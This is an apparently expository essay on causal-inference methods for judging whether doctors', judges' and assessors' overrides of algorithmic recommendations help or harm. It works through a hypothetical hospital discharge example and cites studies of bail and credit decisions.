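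### Remedies that change the question

Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, describe the usual responses to positivity violations as trading the original question for one that the data can answer. A hospital manager who receives such an answer needs to know how much the new question differs from the original. The answer also still depends on unconfoundedness, which none of these methods makes more plausible.

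The simplest response is trimming, or dropping cases with extreme propensities. *Dealing with Limited Overlap in Estimation of Average Treatment Effects* (Crump, Hotz and colleagues, 2009) works out which subsample allows the most precise estimate, and finds that keeping propensities between 0.1 and 0.9 is often close to the best choice. In the hospital, that rule drops the high-score patients, whose propensity of discharge is 0.5%, and the low-score patients, whose propensity is 95%, leaving only the 2,000 middle-score patients. The upper limit is unnecessary here because the hospital's convention already supplies the outcome of admission, but removing it brings back only the low-score patients. Either way, trimming drops the high-score patients, the group the manager asked about.

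Li and colleagues avoid a sharp cutoff by using overlap weights, which weight each case by the probability of the opposite decision. A discharged patient therefore counts in proportion to the chance that doctors would have admitted her, and no weight can exceed 1. The weighted population represents patients in proportion to $e(x)(1-e(x))$, where $e(x)$ is the propensity of discharge, so the patients whom doctors treat least consistently count most. In the low-override log, middle-score patients make up 56% of this population, low-score patients 43% and high-score patients only 1.5%. The estimated relapse rate after discharge is 3.8% if one of the ten high-score patients relapsed and 3.7% if none did.

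The estimate is stable because the ten patients have almost no influence on it. Li and colleagues argue that the overlap population is worth studying in its own right because substantial numbers of these people currently receive each treatment. This is a good argument if a hospital wants to write guidance on borderline patients. But the estimate provides almost no evidence about whether doctors defer too readily when the algorithm recommends admission.

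Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, keeps every patient but considers a smaller change in practice. If $\pi$ is the current probability of an override, the analyst multiplies its odds by a chosen number $\delta$, which gives a new probability

$$q = \frac{\delta\pi}{\delta\pi + 1 - \pi}.$$

Doubling the odds raises a 0.5% chance of override to just under 1%. Each overridden case then has a weight of $q/\pi$, which is at most $\delta$ when $\delta$ is above 1. The table applies this to the 2,000 high-score patients.

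| Change in the odds of discharge | Expected discharges | Weight of each of the ten | Estimated relapses if 0, 1 or 2 of the ten relapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 0, 1, 2 |
| Doubled | 20 | 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 96 | 9.6 | 0, 10, 19 |
| Discharge everyone | 2,000 | 200 | 0, 200, 400 |

The estimates for small changes look precise because they concern few patients. Whether an extra discharge is worthwhile still depends on the relapse risk per patient, and the only evidence about that risk comes from the same ten people. The method therefore puts a bound on the harm a small change could do but doesn't show whether the change would be an improvement. It also assumes that the additional patients would resemble the patients with the same logged features whom doctors already send home. This assumption fails if doctors started with the safest patients, because the additional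 ones would then be riskier.

Kennedy acknowledges that these effects are more descriptive than prescriptive. A hospital can encourage overrides but can't instruct each doctor to double the odds of making one. Incremental effects don't require positivity, because the formula leaves probabilities of zero and one unchanged. For the Australian funding decisions, the formula would correctly give no effect from doubling an override rate of zero.

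When the log contains no overrides, ordinary weighting produces an error that is easy to miss. Suppose that doctors had discharged none of the high-score patients. The weighted estimate for discharging everyone would count no relapses in the high-score group, because the log would contain no discharged patients from that group. The total would be 176, the same as for following every recommendation, as though the hospital could send home 2,000 more patients without any more relapses. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that the size of this bias is the expected result of the decisions that never occur in the log. If the true relapse risk for these patients is 8%, the estimate is 160 relapses too low. Clipping can't correct this error, because there are no large weights to clip.

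They compare three remedies for an organisation that wants to learn a new policy from such a log. It can forbid any decision that the log lacks, extrapolate the missing results with a model, or limit how often the new policy makes decisions with no examples in the log. They found the limit particularly effective and easy to use, though they were considering recommender systems with many possible actions. The hospital's log has no discharges of high-score patients, so forbidding unlogged decisions would mean admitting all such patients, whether or not they should be admitted. A limit is less rigid, and if it allows a new policy to discharge at most 100 of these patients, the estimate can miss at most 100 relapses among them.

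Extrapolation becomes more honest if it produces a range. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, estimate results in the usual way where the log has examples, and elsewhere assume only that average outcomes change gradually with the features. If $\mu(x)$ is the relapse risk at home and $d(x, x')$ the distance between two sets of features, the assumption is

$$|\mu(x) - \mu(x')| \le L\,d(x, x').$$

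The analyst chooses $L$, the largest change in risk per unit of distance that seems plausible. Suppose adjacent score groups are a distance of 1 apart and, again, that no high-score patients went home. The high-score risk must then lie within $L$ of the middle-score risk, which is 5.8%. $L$ must be at least 4.8 percentage points, because the risk rises by that much between the low and middle groups. If $L$ is 4.8 points, the high-score risk is between 1% and 10.6%, or 20 to 212 relapses if all 2,000 went home. If $L$ is 10 points, the risk is between 0% and 15.8%. If the hospital also assumes that risk never falls as the score rises, the lower limit becomes 5.8% in both cases.

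An analyst can then find the $L$ at which the conclusion changes. If a relapse does as much harm as five admissions, discharging the group is worthwhile as long as its risk is below 20%. Its risk stays below 20% for any $L$ up to 14.2 points, about three times the rise between the first two groups. A manager can argue about whether such a steep rise is plausible more easily than about a regression coefficient. But the argument can't be settled from the log, which only shows how fast risk changes below the algorithm's cutoff. The designers may have put the cutoff there because they expected risk to climb steeply above it.

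### What near-total agreement means

Doctors who check every recommendation and almost never find fault will have a very low override rate, but so will doctors who approve recommendations without reading the notes. People who run a decision system may present such a rate as evidence that the algorithm works well, which is a reasonable inference only in the first case.

Suppose doctors properly examine a share $a$ of the cases, disagree with the algorithm in a share $d$ of those, and accept the recommendation in all other cases. The override rate is $a \times d$, and we can estimate only this product from the log. Doctors will discharge ten of 2,000 high-score patients if they examine all of them and disagree about one in 200, or if they examine one in 20 and disagree about one in ten of those. In the second case, they would discharge about 200 patients if they examined everyone, so inattention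 would have prevented about 190 overrides.

Outcomes don't separate the two explanations either. The 1,990 admitted patients have no relapses on record under both explanations. Careful doctors might pick ten unusually safe patients to send home, but a good record among so few could easily be luck.

Research on child protection gives some support to each explanation. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper using US data from 2010 to 2023, finds that after agencies adopted screening algorithms, they did not investigate more reports, and the share of reports they substantiated fell considerably. It argues that workers under time pressure default to the recommendation. The results fit that account, but the share could also fall if attentive workers using the algorithm investigated different families. In Allegheny County, workers noticed many of the scores that a software fault had made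 too low, so people don't always stop checking when they use an algorithm.

If reviewers agree with faulty recommendations as often as with sound ones, they are probably not checking them. The time they spend on a case and the documents they open can also help show whether they are checking, though a reviewer can open a document without thinking about what it says.

Where a rule forbids overrides, reviewers may often disagree with the algorithm without any record of it. About 800 older Australians had asked for a review of their assessment by April 2026. That number doesn't reliably show how often assessors would have objected, because applicants often don't know how the algorithm reached its result and appeals can be cumbersome. The Ombudsman's inquiry did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy. The department could ask assessors to record the funding level they would have chosen,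 while keeping the algorithm's level binding. That would show how often they disagree and about whom, but not how those people would have fared with the other level of funding. The government would have to let some of the assessors' choices take effect to learn that.

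## Overrides based on information missing from the log

An estimated 32 of the 800 patients admitted against the recommendation would have relapsed at home. If doctors acted on information missing from the log, this estimate is wrong by an unknown amount. An analyst can't correct it from the log alone, but can work out how wrong it might be and how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

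### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the missing outcomes. The economist Charles Manski developed it from 1989 onwards for selectively observed outcomes. Any number of the 800 patients, from none to all, might have relapsed at home. With the totals from earlier, the doctors' relapses minus the algorithm's are

$$184 - (144 + m) = 40 - m, \quad 0 \le m \le 800,$$

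which could be anything from +40 to −760.

The log can't rule out either end of this range, though neither is believable. At +40, none of the 800 patients would have relapsed if discharged, even though 2% of the patients whom doctors discharged as recommended did. At −760, the doctors would have picked out 800 of the 944 patients who were going to relapse without admitting anyone needlessly. A longer log wouldn't narrow the range, because its width depends on the share of patients whom doctors admitted against the recommendation (8% here), not on how many patients the hospital sees.

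The bounds limit the harm the overrides could have done to at most 40 extra relapses and 300 extra admissions, but we can't tell from them whether the overrides did any harm. The range narrows under the modest assumption that doctors choose whom to admit at least as well as chance within each score group. Then $m$ is at least about 32, and the difference runs from +8 to −760. The assumption could fail if healthy, anxious patients are better than other patients at persuading doctors to admit them.

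### Limits on what the doctors knew

Sensitivity models limit how much doctors can know about relapse risk beyond what is in the log. The limit falls between unconfoundedness, under which they know nothing more that is relevant, and worst-case bounds, which allow for doctors who foresee every relapse. The analyst can vary the limit to see when the conclusion changes. These models restrict how much risk can differ within a score group, whereas the smoothness bounds used earlier for high-score patients restricted how fast it changes between groups.

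Let $u$ stand for whatever the doctor knew that the log omits, and let $e(x,u)$ be the probability that the doctor discharges a patient with logged features $x$ and unlogged information $u$. The odds of discharge are $o(x,u) = e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))$. Paul Rosenbaum's model, from 1987, compares two patients who look identical in the log:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{o(x,u)}{o(x,u')} \le \Gamma.$$

At $\Gamma = 1$, unlogged information has no effect on decisions. At $\Gamma = 2$, it can make one patient's odds of discharge up to twice the other's.

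The marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares each patient with the average for patients who have the same logged features. With $o(x)$ for the odds based on those features alone,

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{o(x,u)}{o(x)} \le \Lambda.$$

Doctors discharged 75% of middle-score patients, or odds of 3 to 1. If $\Lambda$ is 1.25, each patient's odds must be between 2.4 and 3.75, so the chance of discharge is between 71% and 79%. Two patients' odds can then differ by a factor of up to $\Lambda^2$, so a given value of $\Lambda$ allows for more unlogged information than the same value of $\Gamma$.

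Both models limit the doctors' decisions, but the hospital needs a limit on relapses. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, note that it is enough to let $u$ be the outcome itself, as if the doctor's private information were whether the patient would relapse. Let $\rho_1(x)$ be the relapse risk at home of the patients whom doctors admitted, and $\rho_0(x)$ that of the patients whom they discharged. Bayes' rule then gives

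$$\frac{\rho_1(x)/(1-\rho_1(x))}{\rho_0(x)/(1-\rho_0(x))} \le \Gamma \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\rho_1(x)}{\rho_0(x)} \le \Lambda,$$

with lower limits of $1/\Gamma$ and $1/\Lambda$. Rosenbaum's parameter therefore limits the ratio of the relapse odds, and Tan's limits the ratio of the risks.

A third approach, from Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limits the outcomes directly. The analyst chooses a lower and an upper limit for the difference in mean outcomes, which is the $\delta(x)$ defined earlier:

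$$\underline{\delta}(x) \le \rho_1(x) - \rho_0(x) \le \overline{\delta}(x).$$

Setting both limits to zero gives unconfoundedness, and setting them to $-\rho_0(x)$ and $1-\rho_0(x)$ gives the worst-case bounds. The limits can also be proportional to the observed risk, for example by allowing admitted patients to be at most twice as likely to relapse as similar discharged patients. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes because it is hard to judge how unrecorded information influenced the past choices of judges, doctors or managers. A decision may also depend on several people, as when a bank offers a loan and the applicant turns it down.

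The table applies Rosenbaum's model to the 800 patients.

| Limit on the odds ratio ($\Gamma$) | Relapses if sent home ($m$) | Doctors' relapses minus the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unconfoundedness) | 32 | +8 |
| 1.2 | 27 to 38 | +13 to +2 |
| 1.5 | 22 to 47 | +18 to −7 |
| 2 | 16 to 61 | +24 to −21 |
| 3 | 11 to 87 | +29 to −47 |
| No limit | 0 to 800 | +40 to −760 |

With three score groups, these ranges take a few lines of arithmetic. With many features, the analyst has to search over all the propensities that the limit allows, and a careless search makes the range too wide. In the middle-score group, for example, Tan's model with $\Lambda = 2$ allows each discharged patient a weight between 1.17 and 1.67. Giving the highest weight to the 87 patients who relapsed and the lowest to everyone else, then normalizing, produces about 162 relapses among all 2,000 patients. But before normalizing,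 the weights of the 1,500 discharged patients add up to only 1,794. Requiring them to add up to 2,000, the size of the group, lowers the maximum to 145. Dorn and Guo tightened the model's bounds in 2022 by imposing such a requirement for every set of logged features.

### Break-even values

Choosing a limit in advance is difficult, so analysts often report the value at which the conclusion changes. As noted earlier, the overrides would need a risk ratio of about 1.25 to match the algorithm's relapse total, and about 1.8 to be worth their extra admissions if one relapse counts as much as 17 admissions. These correspond to odds ratios of about 1.27 and 1.9 in Rosenbaum's model. The table compares the three models.

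| Quantity | Equal relapses ($m = 40$) | Worth the extra admissions ($m \approx 57$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of relapse odds ($\Gamma$) | 1.27 | 1.9 |
| Ratio of relapse risks ($\Lambda$) | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| Difference in risk, the same in both groups | 1 percentage point | 3.2 percentage points |

The doctors admitted 25% of middle-score patients. A ratio of 1.27 would require very little skill, since they would only need to have admitted 29% of the middle-score patients who would have relapsed and slightly under 25% of the others. A ratio of 1.9 would require moderate skill, since they would need to have admitted about 37% of those who would have relapsed.

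Break-even values also have sampling error. Given the earlier confidence interval of 26 to 38 relapses, the ratio of risks needed to reach 40 could be as low as 1.05 or as high as 1.5. A hospital that reports 1.25 without this range overstates the precision of its estimate.

Parts of the same conclusion can also have very different break-even values. Kallus and Zhou use Tan's model to choose policies by their worst results within the limit, relative to a baseline such as current practice. Suppose that a relapse does as much harm as 20 admissions and the hospital is deciding where to forbid overrides. The 300 low-score admissions averted an estimated 3 relapses but did as much harm as 15 relapses, so forbidding them is worthwhile unless those patients were more than five times as risky as the low-score patients sent home. Forbidding overrides for high-score patients is worthwhile at any $\Lambda$,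 because the hospital saw what happened to those 500 patients. For middle-score patients, the doctors' admissions already look slightly worthwhile at $\Lambda = 1$, so a cautious hospital would continue to allow them. The evidence against low-score overrides is much more robust than the evidence against overrides as a whole.

Rambachan and colleagues calculated a break-even value for a credit score, using 372,346 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. About a third of the applications led to loans, and 2.0% of those borrowers defaulted within five months. Among funded applications, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it, so it seemed less accurate for poorer applicants. The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded applicants with the same features,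 then raised the limit on how many times as likely they could be. The ranges of possible error for the two income groups began to overlap when this limit reached 1.69. To deny the gap, someone would have to argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones.

At that ratio, the data no longer show a gap, but they don't rule one out. The result also depends on the measure, since the score ranked applicants almost equally well in the two groups, even among funded applications. The squared errors are strangely large for such a rare event, since predicting a 2% risk for everyone would give an error of about 0.02 among funded applications. The exercise is therefore better as an illustration of the method than as an audit of the bank.

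Unlogged information also affects individual decisions. Rambachan and colleagues built a second credit score, based on the highest default risk consistent with a ratio of up to 2. If a bank funded only the least risky third of applications, switching to this score would reverse its decision on 10.1% of all applications.

### Judging whether 1.27 is large

Analysts often judge a break-even value by comparing it with the influence of logged variables. They leave out one variable at a time and measure how much the estimate changes. In the hospital, leaving out the score means comparing the 2% relapse rate among patients discharged as recommended with the 4% estimated for the 800. The ratio of these rates is 2, well above the break-even ratio of 1.25, so a missing variable as important as the score could easily reverse the finding that overrides added relapses.

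The score is a demanding comparison because its designers combined many features to predict relapse. A single observation might be a better comparison. In the earlier example with nurses' notes, doctors admitted 70% of the confused middle-score patients but 20% of the others. Using those notes raises the estimated relapse risk of the 500 middle-score patients whom doctors admitted from 5.8% to about 9.4%, a ratio of 1.6, and raises $m$ from 32 to about 50. This one observation changes the conclusion from 8 extra relapses to 10 fewer, though $m$ is still below the 57 needed to justify the extra beds.

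This comparison assumes that the missing information is about as important as the logged variables, which may not be true. Hospitals record what is easy to measure and what they already know to be useful, which could make the logged variables unusually predictive. But doctors who override an algorithm are often reacting to information it omits, so the missing information could matter more in these 800 cases than any logged variable does. The result also depends on which variables remain in the log. For example, leaving out age makes little difference if the analyst keeps a list of age-related illnesses.

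For these reasons, the comparison can cast doubt on a claim that overrides failed more easily than it can confirm one. The claim is fragile if leaving out an ordinary variable changes the answer. It is stronger if no logged variable comes close to the break-even value, but a doctor might still have known something much more important than any of those variables. Asking doctors why they admitted a random sample of the 800 patients would give more direct evidence, if they recorded their reasons before learning how the patients fared.

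The analyst can sometimes base the limit on a proxy, a related outcome that the organisation observes for everyone. For a mortgage applicant whom the bank refused, the proxy could be a default on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that, among people with the same features, the proxy matches the true outcome equally often whether or not the true outcome is observed. Suppose a proxy matches relapse in 95% of middle-score patients and is positive for 10% of the 500 whom doctors admitted. Between 5% and 15% of those 500, or 25 to 75 patients, would then have relapsed. Even this accurate proxy leaves a wide range, because a 5% error rate is large relative to the risk of relapse. The assumption is also doubtful if admission affects the proxy, as it probably would if the proxy were a later hospital visit.

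### Bounding the difference between two policies

Some ranges are wider than necessary because the analyst bounds each policy's results separately and then subtracts. Guerdan and colleagues bound the difference directly, so unknown outcomes cancel in cases where the two policies agree, as in the recommendation comparison. They call the result a regret interval, where regret is the difference in performance between a proposed policy and the current one.

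The hospital's relapse counts gain nothing from this, because the convention that admitted patients don't relapse already removes the outcomes of the 1,500 high-score patients whom doctors admitted as recommended. But many evaluations use accuracy, which counts needless admissions as errors too. Let $q$ be the number of those 1,500 who would have relapsed at home. The algorithm's errors minus the doctors' are then

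$$(144 + m + 460 + 1500 - q) - (184 + 800 - m + 1500 - q) = 2m - 380.$$

The unknown $q$ cancels, but an analyst who bounds each bracket separately misses this. The top of the resulting range combines the algorithm's worst result with the doctors' best, which would require the same 1,500 patients to be low-risk for one policy and high-risk for the other.

| Limit on the odds ratio | Policies bounded separately | Difference bounded directly |
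|---|---|---|
| No limit | −1,880 to +2,720 | −380 to +1,220 |
| $\Gamma = 3$ | −626 to +62 | −358 to −206 |

With the limit at 3, the direct method shows that the algorithm makes fewer errors than the doctors, while the separate method is inconclusive. Part of the uncertainty therefore came from the analyst's method rather than from the log. The direct method's result doesn't settle whether to forbid overrides, because a relapse and a needless admission count equally in measuring accuracy.

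In simulated data, Guerdan and colleagues found that the direct method could establish a difference in the policies' true positive rates for $\Lambda$ up to 2.3, compared with 1.4 for the separate method. The direct method offers no gain for some measures, such as the outcome rate among the people each policy selects, because outcomes are already observed for the cases both policies select. In small samples, the separate method's wider interval contained the true difference more often, because its extra width absorbed some of the estimation error. The direct method's interval could also miss the true difference when the influence of unlogged information exceeded the assumed limit.

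They also applied the method to enrolment in a care program for high-risk patients. Physicians had decided whom to enrol using an algorithm's risk score and what they learned from the patient, and the proposed policy would enrol people by predicted cost alone. The data were about 48,000 synthetic patient records released by Obermeyer and colleagues, which preserve the means and covariances of the original records. Only about 1% of the patients were in the program, so almost every outcome was missing and the intervals were uninformative without strong assumptions. The researchers therefore kept all 452 enrolled patients and drew 2,000 of the others at random, which raised the enrolment rate to about 18%. They used 40% of this sample to fit the cost model and the rest to compare the policies, with $\Lambda$ set to 1.2.

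The measure was negative predictive value, the share of patients left out of the program who were low-risk. The direct interval showed that this share would be lower under the algorithm alone, for the whole sample and for every subgroup except White patients under 65. The separate intervals supported that conclusion only for patients 65 and over. The direct interval also showed a higher expected loss for the algorithm when leaving out a sick patient was weighted ten times as heavily as enrolling a healthy one.

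This is only weak evidence for keeping the physicians' judgement. A limit of 1.2 is strict for physicians who talk to their patients. Under the same limit, the hospital in the example would conclude that its doctors' overrides added relapses, although a ratio of 1.27 would overturn that conclusion. Dropping most of the unenrolled patients also made the share of missing outcomes much smaller than in the real program. The proposed policy put its cutoff at the 55th percentile of predicted cost, so it would enrol roughly 45% of patients. The comparison therefore combines a change in who gets a place with a large change in how many do. Guerdan and colleagues say the result isn't a conclusive assessment of either policy.

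### Rules that lose whatever the missing outcomes were

Worst-case bounds can sometimes show that one rule is better than another. Suppose doctors discharged 1,200 of the 2,000 high-score patients, and 1,104 of them stayed well. A rule that admits all 2,000 would make at least 1,104 needless admissions. A rule that discharges all 2,000 would make at most 896 errors, even if all 800 unobserved patients would have relapsed. If both kinds of error count equally, the second rule is better regardless of the missing outcomes.

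*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* extends this reasoning to fairness. It measures an algorithm's error rate in each of two groups, and the gap between the groups in how often the algorithm recommends the intervention. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other can improve on one of these measures without doing worse on another. The paper makes no assumption about how people decided whose outcomes to observe. It derives a test for whether some set of values for the missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier. If none would, the paper constructs a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

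Measuring fairness by the rate of intervention helps because that rate doesn't depend on the missing outcomes. As in the regret interval, the analyst must also assume the same values for the missing outcomes when evaluating the current algorithm and every alternative. The intended use is legal, since US employment law can forbid a selection practice that disadvantages a protected group if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Under unconfoundedness and positivity, the method identifies the whole frontier exactly and allows other measures of accuracy and fairness.

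The paper is a preliminary draft, and its software and empirical applications are still in development. It also assumes that the algorithm's output is the only input to the decision, so a hospital could not use its method to value a doctor's private information. The hospital could use it to check whether the algorithm's recommendations are needlessly inaccurate or unfair. This check matters for the ban comparator, because a hospital should know the answer before it forbids overrides.

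### Outcomes under a new version of the algorithm

Reviewers may also respond differently once the organisation updates its algorithm, so past overrides are an uncertain guide to future ones. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use data from a randomized trial of older versions to bound the results of a new one. They make four assumptions, run the new version on the trial's patients, and check which of its predictions would have been correct.

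1. For a given patient, a correct prediction leads to an outcome at least as good as an incorrect one would.
2. People trust a version more if it performs better for that type of patient. More trust improves outcomes when the prediction is correct and worsens them when it is wrong.
3. Some neutral prediction, such as leaving the diagnosis to the radiologist, has the same effect whichever version makes it.
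4. Outcomes have a known minimum and maximum.

Suppose 10 of every 100 patients died in cases where the old version was wrong and the new one would have been right. Under the first assumption, between 0 and 10 would have died with the new version. If the old version was right and the new one would have been wrong, between 10 and 100 would have died. When both versions are right, the second assumption implies that the new one does at least as well if it is more accurate for that type of patient. The third assumption is optional, and dropping it can only widen the bounds. In a partly simulated study, Zhang and colleagues found that using correctness could give narrower bounds than earlier work that relied on a model's overall performance.

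The first assumption is questionable when people override algorithms. A doctor who distrusts the algorithm may respond to a correct warning by doing the opposite, which leaves the patient worse off than no warning or a wrong one would have. The trial data can sometimes show that the assumption is false, if patients did worse on average with a version that was right about them than with one that was wrong, by more than chance would explain. Passing this test is weaker evidence, because the test compares averages while the assumption concerns every patient. Doctors may also react differently to a version that no trial has included.

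The method works best when the correct prediction eventually becomes known for every patient and doesn't depend on what the algorithm predicted. That can be true of a diagnosis, such as whether a patient had pneumonia when the radiologist read the X-ray, but not of whether an admitted patient would have relapsed at home.

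## Using the assignment of cases to different reviewers

Nobody can observe how an admitted patient would have fared at home, but another doctor might have sent a similar patient home. If patients are assigned to doctors at random, different doctors see similar patients on average, even in ways the log doesn't record. Differences in the results then come from the doctors, not the patients. Courts often assign cases to whichever judge is on duty, which can be close to random. Economists have used this to value overrides without assuming that the log contains everything the judges knew.

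### Outcomes from more lenient reviewers

Suppose the hospital's patients see whichever doctor is free, and the analyst divides the doctors into a stricter half and a more lenient half. Each half sees 5,000 patients, of whom 3,000 have low scores, 1,000 have middle scores and 1,000 have high scores.

| Score | Stricter half: discharged | Relapses | Lenient half: discharged | Relapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
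| Low | 2,800 | 28 (1%) | 2,900 | 29 (1%) |
| Middle | 600 | 30 (5%) | 900 | 57 (6.3%) |
| High | 200 | 16 (8%) | 300 | 24 (8%) |
| All | 3,600 | 74 | 4,100 | 110 |

Under unconfoundedness, doctors choose which middle-score patients to discharge no better than chance, so the relapse rate after discharge should be the same for the lenient and strict halves of the doctors, apart from luck. Here the rate is higher for the lenient half, as it would be if the stricter doctors had kept some of the riskier patients in hospital. Random assignment therefore lets the analyst test unconfoundedness rather than having to assume it.

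Comparing lenient and stricter doctors also narrows the worst-case bounds. The lenient doctors admitted only 100 of their 1,000 middle-score patients and saw 57 relapses among the rest, so between 5.7% and 15.7% of the 1,000 would have relapsed if all had been sent home. The stricter doctors' patients have the same average risk, so the range applies to them too. Of the 500 middle-score patients the two groups of doctors admitted, between 27 and 227 would have relapsed at home. Without the comparison, the range would be 0 to 500.

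To get a single number, the analyst has to guess the risk of the last 100 patients. The relapse rate rose by 1.3 percentage points as the discharge rate rose from 60% to 90%, so extending the trend in a straight line gives about 6.8% at 100%. That implies about 136 relapses if all 2,000 middle-score patients were discharged. The log records 87 of them, which leaves 49 for the 500 admitted patients. Adding 3 for the low-score group gives an $m$ of about 52, so the overrides prevented about 12 more relapses than they caused. The estimate under unconfoundedness was that they caused 8 more than they prevented. The 6.8% is close to the 6.7% estimated earlier from the nurses' notes, and the analyst found it without using them.

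The disadvantage is lower precision, with a 95% confidence interval for $m$ of roughly 16 to 87, compared with 26 to 38 under unconfoundedness. At the bottom of that range the overrides added relapses, and at the top they were well worth the extra beds, so 10,000 patients are too few to settle the question this way. The method does not work for high-score patients, because the two halves discharged 20% and 30% of them, and the line would have to extend seven times as far as the gap between the halves.

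### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues named the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper. In the same paper, they proposed contraction, a three-step method that avoids extrapolation.

1. Take the cases of the most lenient reviewer, whose log has the fewest missing outcomes.
2. Among the people this reviewer released, detain the ones the algorithm scores as riskiest until the release rate falls to that of a stricter reviewer.
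3. Count the bad outcomes among those who remain and compare them with the stricter reviewer's.

The log contains every outcome needed for the third step, because the lenient reviewer released everyone who remains. The analyst has to assume only that the reviewers received similar cases, and nothing about what they knew.

In the hospital, the lenient half of the doctors discharged 4,100 patients and the stricter half discharged 3,600, so the analyst must admit another 500 of the lenient half's patients, starting with the highest scores. These are all 300 high-score patients, who had 24 relapses, and 200 of the 900 middle-score patients, who would account for about 13. That leaves about 73 relapses among the patients still discharged, compared with 74 for the stricter doctors. On this evidence, the score and the stricter doctors were about equally good at choosing whom else to admit.

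Contraction can only make a lenient reviewer's decisions stricter. The lenient doctors admitted 100 low-score patients whom the algorithm would have sent home, and contraction leaves those patients in hospital. It therefore evaluates a mixture of the lenient doctors and the algorithm, which can make the algorithm look worse than it is. With the extrapolated risk of 6.8%, the algorithm alone would discharge 3,000 low-score and 600 middle-score patients, of whom about 71 would relapse. The difference between the mixture and the algorithm alone is small here because the lenient doctors admitted few low-score patients. It would be larger if even the most lenient reviewer detained many people.

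In a 2018 study, Jon Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and three colleagues applied contraction to bail decisions in New York City. They ranked judges by leniency, started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth had released, and used a machine-learning model to choose whom else to detain. The model's choices were substantially better than those of the stricter judges. The results are strong evidence that a model can predict misconduct better than a judge working alone. The study did not measure the value of overrides, though, because the judges hadn't seen the model's predictions. If they had, they might have overridden the model only where they had information it lacked.

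### Extrapolating to full release

The bail study by Angelova and colleagues does measure overrides, because its 62 judges saw the algorithm's recommendation in all 37,855 cases. To compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, the researchers needed $M_s$, the misconduct rate if everyone with a score up to the cutoff $s$ were released.

They estimated it by comparing judges. For each cutoff, they kept only the defendants with scores at or below it and calculated the share whom each judge released, $R_{js}$, and the misconduct rate among those released, $M_{js}$. They then fitted a straight line across the judges, giving more weight to judges whose misconduct rates they could estimate precisely:

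$$M_{js} = \alpha_s + \beta_s R_{js} + \varepsilon_{js}, \qquad \hat M_s = \alpha_s + \beta_s.$$

The estimate $\hat M_s$ is the height of the line at a release rate of 100%. A judge who releases everyone below the cutoff makes no selection among them, so her misconduct rate is their average risk. If assignment is random, that average is the same for every judge's defendants. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) similarly used judge assignment to estimate average misconduct risk by race, in order to compare release rates fairly.

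Repeating the exercise at nine cutoffs produced a curve for the algorithm. These are five of the points.

| Detailed risk score | Share of defendants released | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 or below | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 17 or below | 79.9% | 13.0% |
| 18 or below (the algorithm's own cutoff) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
| 20 or below | 92.1% | 14.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% |

The researchers joined the points with straight lines to get a misconduct rate for any judge's release rate. Judges released 83% of defendants overall, and at that release rate the curve gives a misconduct rate of about 13.5%. The actual rate among the people they released was 15.9%, or 2.4 percentage points higher. Averaging the judges' individual gaps gives the same difference, with a standard error of 0.5. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm's ranking at the judges' existing release rates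 would prevent about 300 offences a year.

After correcting for chance variation in the judges' results, the 2023 working paper estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. It also estimated that 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same 90% and 10%, and again concludes that most judges' overrides were no better than random.

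Without the comparison between judges, it would have been almost impossible to tell from the log how many judges did worse than the algorithm. The share could have been anywhere from 0%, if every detained defendant would have committed misconduct after release, to 98%, if none would have.

### How secure the two findings are

The finding about the algorithm is much more secure than the finding about the lottery, as the study's own checks make clear.

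| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Flexible curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and period | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| Felony charges only | 78% | 14% |
| Other charges only | 81% | 80% |

The first column never falls below about 75%, but the second ranges from 14% to 92%. Even in the main analysis, the 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points.

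The lottery comparison depends on the estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released. Since 15.9% of the 83% whom judges released did so, the estimate implies that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have, and that judges were detaining people who were safer on average than those they released. That seems unlikely, at least for defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, since the ones judges detained had more prior arrests and were more often on parole or probation. The margin of error also allows a rate of about 20% among the detained, which would mean that judges had some ability to identify risky defendants.

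Angelova and colleagues estimate that releasing all 37,855 defendants would have lowered the misconduct rate among those released. But it would have led to roughly 580 more cases with misconduct over the study period, because more people would have been free to commit it.

The line could also be misleading if judges' skill is related to their leniency. Suppose the true relapse risk of the hospital's middle-score patients is 7%. The stricter doctors discharge 60% of them at random and see a 7% relapse rate, while the lenient doctors discharge 90%, choose well, and see 6%. A line through these two points falls to about 5.7% at full discharge, although the true rate is 7%. This would make the algorithm look better than it is and the doctors look worse.

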